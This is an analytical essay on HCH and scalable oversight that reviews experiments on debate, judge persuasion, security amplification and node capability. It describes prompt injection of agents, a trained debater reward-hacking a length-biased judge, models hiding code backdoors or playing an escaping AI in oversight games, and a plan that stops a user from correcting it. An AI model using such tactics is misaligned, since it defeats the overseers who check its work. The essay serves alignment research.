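The human gain may also depend on the debater. Opus 4.5 was told to defend the false statements but had no training in how to do it well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. If that holds for Opus 4.5, the true side had an advantage in these debates that it would lose against a debater trained to defend false statements.

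### Votes and discussions

Groups of people did better than individuals. Carro and colleagues sorted human judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted in proportion to confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it.

Most of that rise came from reading the debate. The groups were drawn from the 324 people, who were right 58.6% of the time after reading, and three independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority 62.8% of the time. So voting probably added about four points, and weighting votes by confidence about three more.

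Neither kind of vote clearly helped the models, but the test was very different. Each panel had three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, and in half the panels most of the copies were assigned a false belief. After the debate, three-copy panels with mostly true beliefs voted correctly 95% of the time, and those with mostly false beliefs 12% of the time. The average across both groups was bound to stay near one half as long as the copies followed their instructions, so this is weak evidence about voting, even apart from the mistakes that copies of one model share. The team did not test votes among different models.

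Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although their confidence rose again. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, as copies in the minority often switched to the majority's answer whether or not they had been right. Panels of seven drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those models also had different demographic personas, which may explain part of the improvement. Strong HCH lets copies of one person talk to each other, and these results are a reason to doubt that talking would correct a mistake most of the copies share.

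### The COVID-19 debates

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of model judges. They chose 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued with the help of reference sources. Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 consultancies.

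In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the right one. Only 49% of these people still had the right answer at the end, and among those with mainstream views, only 40% did. A parent node that receives one confident reply from a mistaken child may be misled in the same way.

GPT-4o was also the main model judge, and its final accuracy after debates was 69.8%, about the same as the human judges'. When Rahman and colleagues gave it personas based on the human judges' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, it scored 78.5%. These scores include the effect of what GPT-4o had already learned about COVID-19, so they don't show how much it learned from the debates. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so the only gap between them was in access to the sources.

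Agreement between the model's and a person's verdicts on the same debate is a more useful measure of transfer. Without personas, they agreed 67.9% of the time, whereas two independent judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 69.8% would agree about 58% of the time. With personas, they agreed 66.1% of the time, compared with about 61% expected from accuracy alone. The personas made GPT-4o a better judge of debates but, if anything, less like the people they described. In consultancies, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

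### Checking a critic or quoting it

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles to look for a rule that predicts when a second opinion will help. Such a rule would be useful to a node in an HCH tree. The judges, all of them models, saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution.

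Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic had said. For example, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

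Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so we can't tell which one matters. But if the critic must be better than the judge, that's a problem for HCH, where the critic would be a copy of the judge. The copy could have an advantage only by using its time and its own subquestions to look for a fault that the parent had no time to look for. One round of criticism might be enough, since further rebuttals left 94–99% of the judges' verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings.

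People who are given a chance to check an answer may not use it well. When Recchia and colleagues let people research GPT-4's answers online, the people became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. In a separate experiment, GPT-4 got 75% of the questions right, and some people read its arguments for both answers before they talked to it. Reading the arguments helped them when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

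### Which arguments work on which judge

People and models can be equally accurate and still be misled by different arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The study collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to play the original poster. The models misjudged 41–46% of the replies, while guessing would misjudge about 50%. The models agreed with each other much more than with the posters.

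Both people and models favoured long replies with links to evidence. But people responded better to replies that added something new, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. People also responded better to confident wording, which had no clear effect on models. Models gave less weight than people to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility.

Each label records how one stranger reacted to one reply, and other people might not predict that reaction much better than the models did. The labels also show what persuaded people, which may not have been true. Still, the differences in what persuades people and models suggest that an AI system trained to convince model judges could learn habits that don't persuade people, or miss ones that do.

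In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe how such training can go wrong. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high as training went on. But in early trials, the critic learned to write increasingly long objections and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated objections properly.

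The judge in this experiment voted eight times on every attempt. Human sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each, so eight human votes would take almost an hour and a half. Developers who train debaters on many thousands of attempts will have to use models as judges, and the debaters will learn the weaknesses of those models. People might not share a bias towards long answers, but their own weaknesses would go untested until they judged the trained debaters.

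## Questions written to mislead a node

A debater that trains against one judge can learn that judge's weaknesses, and the questions passed around a tree can exploit a node's weaknesses too. Some messages might make a worker stop trying to help, which is worse than producing a wrong answer. Christiano calls such a message an attack. His example is a clever argument that convinces a copy of himself to sabotage the other copies' work.

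In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano separates attacks from bad behaviour that happens by chance. Suppose a person acts destructively at random on one day in a million. Three copies who decide by majority would go wrong only if at least two of them had such a day at once, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion if their bad days are independent. Christiano calls this reliability amplification. It doesn't help against an attack, because copies who read the same argument all react in the same way. Security amplification is the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of its members.

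### How a tree can mislead itself

A tree can run into an attack even if nobody is hostile. Each person has heard only a tiny share of the questions they could be asked, and a large tree asks far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. Suppose one question in 100 million would turn Hugh against the task, and the tree's questions are like random draws. A tree with a million calls has a 1% chance of asking at least one such question. A tree with a billion calls, roughly the size that Christiano thought might reach general relativity starting without calculus, would ask around ten such questions.

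Nodes in a real tree choose their questions rather than drawing them at random, and the way they choose can raise the risk of being misled. For example, a node that wants to know whether a policy is wise might ask 1,000 copies for their best argument in favour, ask other copies which argument is the most convincing, and then read the winner. This procedure selects arguments that are unusually good at convincing Hugh. Many of them will convince him because they are right, but an argument that works through a flaw in his thinking will do just as well, even if every copy acts in good faith.

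### Splitting questions until they are safe

Christiano's remedy is to keep each copy from seeing anything complicated enough to contain an attack. The copies divide the input and pass most of it around as pointers, without opening them. His argument has four steps:

1. Some questions are too simple to divide any further. Assume that all of these are safe.
2. Let k be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and give the group a question at least that complex.
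3. The group divides the question into pieces simpler than k. None of these can be an attack, because the simplest attack has complexity k.
4. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than k. Now treat the group as a single worker, build a larger group out of such workers, and repeat until nobody could find an attack.

The third step needs a measure of complexity under which subquestions are simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano imagines drawing questions at random, using a mixture of harmless methods. If μ(Q) is the probability of drawing the question Q, its complexity is −log μ(Q), so rare questions count as complex. Half the time, the method is to draw some other question and then choose one of its N subquestions. A subquestion Q′ that could come from several parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on therefore has a probability of more than

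(μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

With N = 16, the sum is divided by 32. If at least 32 equally likely parents could lead to the same subquestion, the subquestion is more probable than any of them, and therefore simpler. A question about the price of a litre of petrol easily passes this test, because thousands of questions about car journeys could lead to it. A subquestion that repeats its parent's entire text might fail, because anyone who saw it could guess its parent. A safe split has to discard information, which is also how the wedding tree lost the children's ages.

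Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition and expects that somebody can find a better one. The first step, that the simplest questions are safe, is easier to test. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. If they try to write attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would with random questions. Their year of work could then equal checking 20 million to two billion random questions. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ (100 million) questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those numbers the attacks would begin.

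### High and low bandwidth

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, points out that this is a very different job from the one most readers imagine for the human in HCH. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the input and the subanswers as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can see only inputs from a fixed, limited set. Saunders works out what Christiano's two numbers would mean in practice:

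| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

High bandwidth is riskier because one misled copy can pass the harmful message to others. The more copies a tree uses, the more likely it is that at least one is misled. A misled copy that can send only ten words is much less likely to persuade its parent.

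Nearly all the experiments with people and models have used high bandwidth. Even Ought's judges, who were limited to 400 to 650 characters, could read roughly 70 to 110 words. MAKER comes closer to low bandwidth, because its 20 disks have only about 3.5 billion possible arrangements (3²⁰) and the rest of the prompt hardly varied. But its designers had to write the whole strategy beforehand.

Saunders argues that if high-bandwidth oversight fails, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too. Difficulties like those in Ought's relay would therefore count against both if better practice couldn't remove them. Success with high-bandwidth oversight is weaker evidence that low-bandwidth oversight would work, because someone would still have to divide each subtask into pieces of a few words.

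### One letter, read in two ways

In an invented example, a tenant asks whether a letter from her landlord tells her to move out by 31 March. Most of the two-page letter is about how ill the landlord's father is and how any decent tenant would make room for him. The sentence "Should you decide not to renew, please return your keys by 31 March" appears near the end.

A high-bandwidth copy of Hugh reads the whole letter in a few minutes. He sees that the date applies only if she chooses to leave, so the right answer is no. But he has also read two pages of emotional pressure. If he is easily moved, he may tell her that she ought to go, and his answer may repeat the father's story, which can then influence the copy above him.

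Now suppose no copy may see more than ten words. The top copy sees "Does [letter] require [tenant] to leave by [date]?" and passes on the pointers unopened. Other copies look for the parts of the letter that mention the date. One sees "please return your keys by 31 March" and labels it an instruction. Another sees "should you decide not to renew" and labels it a question, because it looks like one on its own. The top copy learns that the letter contains an instruction with that date and answers yes.

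The father's story had no effect on this tree. The copy who saw "my father has nowhere else to live" only had to label it as a statement about the father. But the tree still got the answer wrong because it missed something that almost any adult reader of English would notice.

The tree can recover if its copies, before labeling an instruction, check whether the words before it set a condition. One copy could then be asked "Does a clause starting 'should you' usually set a condition?" and answer yes. That corrects the reading of this sentence, but somebody had to write down a grammar rule that the first reader used without thinking. Ordinary letters depend on thousands of such rules, and on tone and social knowledge that are harder to put into words.

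### What is left of the human

Wei Dai made this objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to Christiano. ("Corrigible" here means roughly that a system tries to help its user and leaves the user in control.) People can't state most of what they know about understanding a request or being helpful, and they can use this knowledge only when they see the whole request. If each person sees only a small piece, Wei Dai expects the system to be overly literal and to misread ambiguous sentences without noticing.

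Christiano accepts that splitting destroys some abilities. His example, from Wei Dai, is translation. If no copy sees a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the tree may know no French and only be able to suggest using a dictionary. He calls the person who remains an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still learn to use outside sources, including human experts. Wei Dai replied that the same problem applies to consulting experts, who may be misled if the tree consults them in large pieces and can't pass on what they know if it consults them in small ones.

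Some intuitive abilities may survive being split among copies better than one would expect. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two players disagree about what is in a picture. One claims that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports the claim about the ears with claims about lines and angles, until the judge needs to look at only one pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily. This suggests that copies who each see one pixel could classify a picture, though very differently from a person who looks at it. Three rounds among people who know the theory are little evidence about harder judgments, such as what a user would consider a betrayal.

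In the comments under Wei Dai's post, Saunders argued that the person at a node needn't discover every ambiguity alone. AI researchers could study the problem for a long time and then train the person in what to do. Wei Dai answered that the people would then be "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm, and asked why the researchers shouldn't just program it. Christiano gave two reasons. Training could turn an algorithm that's far too slow into one that competes with other AI systems, and short human answers can still express much more than hand-written code. He thought the first reason was more important, but it applies to any algorithm, with or without a human in it.

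The usual argument for human nodes is that they bring common sense and human values to each step. That argument applies to the high-bandwidth reader of the landlord's letter, but much less to a reader limited to ten words. Saunders describes the restricted version as people working out how to reason explicitly and an AI then learning from that reasoning, which is a different plan from learning to reason from humans.

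But the limit would make results easier to transfer. As Saunders notes, a person who can receive only a fixed set of inputs could be replaced by a table of their answers. A model that gave the same 100 million answers as Hugh would produce the same tree, even if it differed from him in every other way. Researchers could compare the two on a random sample. If 3,000 answers all matched, the true rate of disagreement would probably be below 0.1%. That could still leave up to about 100,000 answers that differ, and a sample of 3,000 would very likely miss a handful of dangerous ones.

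### Harm from harmless steps

Splitting a task into small pieces also doesn't prevent a tree from going wrong as a whole while each node behaves well. Suppose a tree asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look sensible, but the description is bound to contain mistakes, and answering the second question means treating it as perfect. The best plan according to the description may even be to stop the user from correcting it.

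Christiano would instead ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user. Saunders and Wei Dai both misunderstood the example when they first read it. They had thought hard about the proposal, so an ordinary participant in an experiment would probably miss the difference too, and so might a model.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives a more everyday example. One group of copies wants to raise YouTube's revenue and suggests increasing the number of views. A second group, which doesn't know what the views are for, counts each view three times. A low-bandwidth tree seems especially prone to this, since its copies see little of the purpose behind their work.

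The FAQ also discusses an AI that leads a person to a terrible conclusion through reasoning the person approves of at every step. It describes this as potentially severe, but no different from what a very capable human assistant might do by accident, and outside what Christiano's approach is meant to prevent. More rational people should also be harder to mislead this way. If so, the choice of Hugh matters a great deal, because a tree of his copies contains nobody more rational than he is.

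### How exposed each worker is

A person at work and a perfect imitation of that person would be fooled by the same messages on first reading. They differ in how many chances an adversary gets and in what happens afterwards:

| | Live human | Imitated human | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can try many versions of a message | Only a few | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers earlier attempts | Yes | No | Only if they are in the prompt |
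| Gets tired | Yes | No, if every call starts rested | No |
| Can ask someone with different weaknesses | Yes | No, only copies | Only if the designer adds another model |

Suppose one message in 10,000 would mislead a given worker. Someone who can try 10,000 unrelated messages on a copy has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it on every other copy. A person would become suspicious long before the 10,000th message, and might warn a colleague. But memory can also make people easier to mislead, because repeated contact can wear them down or build misplaced trust. A copy that starts afresh each time avoids both.

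The imitated human therefore has a person's weaknesses and much of a model's exposure to misleading questions. An experiment in which live people resist a misleading question may make HCH look safer than it is, because those people have memories and colleagues that the copies would lack. A trained imitation would probably also have weaknesses that Hugh never had.

Being able to repeat questions also helps defenders. Asking a person 100 million questions would cost about $12.5 million, at 30 seconds each and $15 an hour. Asking a model would cost about $110,000, at the price per call that Meyerson and colleagues estimated for gpt-4.1-mini. Developers could therefore test a model, or an imitation of Hugh, far more thoroughly than they could test Hugh himself. They would still need a way to recognise bad answers.

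Testing single nodes isn't enough. According to *Architecture matters for multi agent security*, most security research on language models still looks at one model or agent at a time, although there are reasons to think that "hardening the parts doesn't harden the whole". If 200 nodes each read a different passage containing a misleading instruction, and each has an independent 1% chance of following it, the chance that at least one will is 87%. The damage then depends on what the nodes above do with the misled node's answer.

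### Planted instructions and changed minds

The best-studied weakness of models is that they sometimes obey instructions that someone other than the user has planted in the text they are reading, such as a web page. How often this happens varies greatly between models. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues describe their earlier tests in Magentic Marketplace, an environment where AI agents trade with each other. Smaller models, including GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b, were significantly vulnerable to planted instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to the same ones.

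These are all older models, and a model that resists nearly all of one set of attacks may still be vulnerable to others. The article by Huang and colleagues is about generating strategies that models have not met before, and as its title indicates, such strategies can break AI agents. A low failure rate on familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence about a large tree, which may produce unfamiliar questions on its own.

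For people, the closest measurements come from the consultancy experiments of 2025 and 2026. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, 140 people began with the right answer and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong one, and about 71 of them gave up the right answer. Across all the consultancy sessions, the number of right answers fell by only about six, so the other sessions must have produced about 65 more gains than losses. People seem to have followed the consultant toward both right and wrong answers, as they did in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues.

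The 51% who lost their right answer and a model's failure rate measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that people are easier to mislead. A model fails when it follows a planted instruction instead of doing what its user asked. A person who changes their mind after a conversation may have weighed the arguments honestly and still got the answer wrong, and some people would have changed their answer on a second look anyway. The consultants also had several minutes to respond to each person's doubts, while a planted instruction is usually a fixed piece of text. The rate for models depends on which attacks the researchers chose, and the rate for people depends on the topic and how sure each person was at the start.

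The percentages also measure different things. If half of a group of people change their minds, the other half can still object, but copies of one person would all change theirs together. A study of many people can't show which of them would be safe to use as Hugh.

A fairer comparison would give people and models the same request and the same passage containing misleading text, and count how often each departs from the request. To learn about HCH, researchers would also have to test one person on a great many such passages without letting that person learn from the earlier ones, which is nearly impossible with a live human.

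## How capable a node must be

Even if nobody can mislead a tree, its nodes still have to be good enough for the work. Some supporters of HCH think ordinary people are good enough because they are universal reasoners, meaning that with enough time and copies they could in principle carry out any reasoning. Christiano reportedly doesn't count chimpanzees as universal but thinks most people above some level of intelligence are.

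### Why people might be universal

The claim is easiest to accept for tasks that only require following rules. Nearly every adult can read a short instruction, look up a symbol and write down another, which is enough to carry out one step of any computer program. Copies of such a person who share memory can therefore run the whole program, as the results on complexity classes showed. But someone has to choose the program, and nobody knows which program would discover general relativity.

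In the stronger sense of universality, the tree also has to find the ideas. The main reason to expect that it could is that hard insights often look like chains of easier ones. Given a hard math problem, one copy can list possible approaches. Other copies can each try one and treat any obstacle as a new problem. The copies can even divide the work of making the list. One can pick out a feature of the problem, and another can ask whether anyone has solved a problem with that feature before.

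Another argument uses IQ scores. Most mathematical progress came from people with IQs under 180, so suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes the work take 100 times as long. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. The ten-level tree that Christiano discussed with a commenter contained about three million years of work. Three more levels would multiply that by 1,000, to about three billion years, which would be enough.

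This argument has no clear stopping point. One could add steps from 120 to 100 and on down to a chimpanzee, and conclude that chimpanzees could prove the theorem too. If they can't, then at some step 100 years no longer substitute for one, and no amount of time would be enough. The argument gives no reason to think that this happens below 120 rather than between 160 and 180.

### What copies might never work out

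The IQ argument also imagines one person who keeps learning for two billion years. A copy in Ought's version of the tree has 15 minutes and starts fresh each time. The usual reply is that strong HCH can store what the copies learn in shared memory, and the copies can follow these notes without understanding the whole, like ants in a colony. That works if every step can be made small enough for someone without that understanding. If a step takes two years of study to understand, a copy with 15 minutes can only follow instructions for it.

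Hubinger's worry about flashes of insight is similar. Suppose a proof depends on noticing that two ideas from distant fields fit together. A parent who already suspects this can put both ideas in one subquestion, but then the parent has had the insight. Otherwise, the tree can try every pair. With 10,000 ideas there are about 50 million pairs, which is few by HCH's standards, though there are about 167 billion combinations of three. So brute force can sometimes replace insight, if a copy who sees the right combination recognises it in time.

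Knowledge that people learn from data is harder to replace. A tree of people could play the board game Go by searching through possible moves, but a typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking only four moves ahead means considering about four billion positions. Strong players avoid most of this search because they have learned from thousands of games which positions look promising, and they can't write most of that knowledge down. Translation is harder still because the tree can't fall back on search. At some point the tree would have to rely on statistical regularities that nobody can explain.

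In principle, the copies could learn those regularities by training a neural network by hand, one multiplication at a time. The tree would then contain the knowledge, but as numbers that none of its members could interpret. It would be more capable, but the main reason for using people in it would be gone, because their approval of each multiplication is no evidence that they would approve of the network's answers.

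Universality therefore doesn't rule out that nodes may still need to be very capable in practice. It concerns trees with unlimited calls, but anyone who builds a tree can make only a limited number of calls and needs to know how capable the nodes must be for that number to be enough.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of oversight changes with ability. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. Language models played both roles against each other in four games, and each model received separate ratings as Guard and Houdini.

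The ratings are Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H the Houdini's, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

The team compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected a graph with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all and its rating stays flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until the model plays about as well as anyone can, then levels off. The first bend is a threshold much like the one that matters for HCH, but for a single player rather than a tree. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game, where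 the models wrote programs to play for them.

In the oversight games, the slopes varied a lot:

| Game | What the Houdini does | Guard's rating as ability rises | Houdini's rating as ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues before a judge | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
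| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape | Rises | Flat | 9.4% |

The Guard judged three-round debates. More capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters didn't mislead judges more often. That makes sense, because a stronger model was also arguing for the truth. This is good news for people, since it suggests that a judge's own ability matters more than the gap between judge and debaters. However, the experiment covered only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset the judges' ratings hardly rose with general ability either.

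The 51.7% is only 1.7 points above what a judge would get by flipping a coin, though it is much higher than the other success rates. It is also an extrapolation, because the models' Arena scores spanned only 274 points (1,103 to 1,377) and no Guard in the experiment faced a Houdini 400 points above it. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, and nobody has checked whether the straight lines continue up to today's models.

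### Crossing a large gap in steps

The estimates in the table also assume that the overseer can work in stages, as in iterated amplification. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply each stage's chance of success and look for the best number of stages.

Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating as either Guard or Houdini. Suppose also that Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal ability. In a single stage, the Guard is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With four stages of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so all four succeed with probability 0.76⁴, or 33%. Dividing the gap into five equal stages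 would slightly lower the probability that all succeed.

If the game gives Guards no advantage at equal ability, a single stage is always best, and in this example it succeeds only 1% of the time. Adding stages doesn't help when hiding a fault is as easy as finding one. A parent and child in HCH always have equal ability, so the advantage at equal ability is the relevant figure for them. But the child isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the Guards' results probably make checking look harder than it would be in HCH.

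### Placing a person on the same scale

Every Guard in these games was a language model. To rate a person on the same scale, researchers would need that person to play the Guard against models that already have ratings. Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so people who played only each other would get ratings that couldn't be compared with the models'.

If a person wins a share w of their games, their rating is the Houdini's rating plus 400 × log₁₀(w/(1 − w)), so someone who wins 60% of games against a Houdini rated 1,000 would have a rating of about 1,070. Knowing this rating to within 20 points either way would take roughly 1,160 games. At 11 minutes each, about as long as a human session in the COVID-19 debates, that is more than 200 hours. The person would get a lot of practice in that time, so the rating would no longer reflect their skill at the start.

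Researchers can't use the line fitted to models to predict how well a person would play a game from their general ability. A person who wrote answers for Chatbot Arena on every subject would probably do badly against current models, but might still be a good Guard. The faults in Backdoor Code, for example, had to get past automated tests and a model, but Engels and colleagues note that they are often obvious to humans. People could therefore be far above the models' line in that game. Researchers would need to fit a separate line for humans in each game by measuring several people with different skills.

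Even a measured rating may not reflect skill at oversight. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 324 people judged correctly 58.6% of the time after a debate, compared with 90.4% for GPT-5.2. The formula puts the people about 330 points below GPT-5.2, but they were already about 310 points below it before the debate, so nearly all of the difference comes from what the judges knew beforehand.

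### Judging research proposals

Those debates had right answers, but often nobody can say for certain which of two proposed research projects is better, so research judgment is a harder test of a node. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in total. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal, close to Ought's 15 minutes per node.

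The test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Scores from researchers outside the discussion agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

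It isn't clear that even Fable 5 did better than chance. Someone guessing would score 60% or more on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, and the best of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence that it wasn't just guessing. The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing usually produces, roughly 40% to 60%, so even the lowest score doesn't show that a model does worse than chance.

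The human figure needs as much care, because it applies to pairs that the benchmark's makers selected because one researcher saw a clear difference. When pairs of proposals for the same question were not selected for confidence, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it. Only strongly confident judgments made after discussion did clearly better than chance, at 68%, and these made up fewer than one in five. In the comments on the forum post about *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

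### What a tree could do with such judgments

Suppose a tree has to choose the best of eight proposals by comparing them in pairs, with the winners going on to the next round. The best proposal has to win three comparisons. If each comparison is right 77% of the time, the tree chooses the best proposal 46% of the time. If each comparison is right 60% of the time, this falls to 22%, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random.

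Repeating each comparison and taking a vote helps only if each one is more likely right than wrong and the errors vary. Fable 5's errors don't look random. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its 60% average over all 92 pairs implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Voting would make the results on those 18 pairs worse. A parent node that asks several copies for ideas has to make same-question comparisons, because all the ideas answer its own question.

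Baig and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models' tendency to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, even though the models and the researchers were both instructed not to concentrate on that. When the team hid the question, models' scores on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. This weakness may matter less in a tree than in the test, since a parent usually needs an answer to its question. But if a parent asks a poor question, a child that proposes something better would help, and these models would tend to rate that child lower.

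A tree of people would also have difficulty, since experts will agree no more often than chance on most comparisons between ideas for the same question. Copies of a single researcher would agree, but only because they share the same judgment. But the researchers could tell, to some extent, when their own judgments were reliable. A human node that answers "not sure" to most comparisons and is right about the rest could still be useful if the tree uses its remaining calls to find out more.

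### Subtasks on which experts still disagree

Decomposition ought to help by turning one vague judgment into several clear ones. Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements in the researchers' recorded discussions by cause, which gives an idea of how far that could work. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work. Extra calls could fix both, by rereading the text or searching the literature.

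Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease. A tree can have a subquestion for each of these, but "Will this technique generalise?" is as open to dispute as the original question. Settling that question might require running the experiment that the proposal describes, and no experiment would settle how much novelty is worth.

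Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect problems like this throughout alignment research. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though few people could define one precisely. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgment is systematically wrong.

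Small tasks that look crisp can contain fuzzy ones. To count how often a model fails tests for bad behaviour, for example, someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic situation, and whether a particular reply counts as a failure. Each of those decisions affects what the final number means, and the node that receives the number may never be told about them.

Combining the answers is also a fuzzy task. Suppose three nodes each study a different safety test and correctly report that it would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three would miss it 0.1% of the time. But if they all rely on the model not realising it is being tested, they may fail together, and the true figure could be close to 10%. A parent that assumed independence would then be wrong by a factor of nearly 100, although every child was right. Bowkis and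 colleagues argue that existing methods of dividing up oversight, including debate, lack a good solution to this problem.

Their argument counts against human nodes too. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, so a node tested on its agreement with experts would have scored higher for believing in it. Physicists corrected the mistake because later experiments exposed it. Alignment researchers may not get that chance if the first sign that a safety assessment was wrong is a dangerous system already in use. Without a new experiment, most nodes in a tree of physicists from 1880 would probably have gone on assuming that the aether exists, however finely the tree divided the question.

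Bowkis and colleagues think that errors in AI research will be even harder to catch, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. That seems plausible, though they argue for it without measuring how often it happens. The problem also applies mainly to work without an independent check. Anthropic has built automated researchers that look for ways to fix one alignment failure at a time, and an objective benchmark measures whether each fix works. A tree with such a benchmark can use nodes that judge proposals poorly, because it can try the proposals and keep the ones that succeed.

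### Above one threshold and below another

The phrase "research taste" covers both kinds of work, and models perform very differently on the two. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan more. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 was not in the TASTE experiment, so this doesn't compare the same model on both kinds of work. But the problems in *TasteVal* have scores, so a bad idea shows up in the results.

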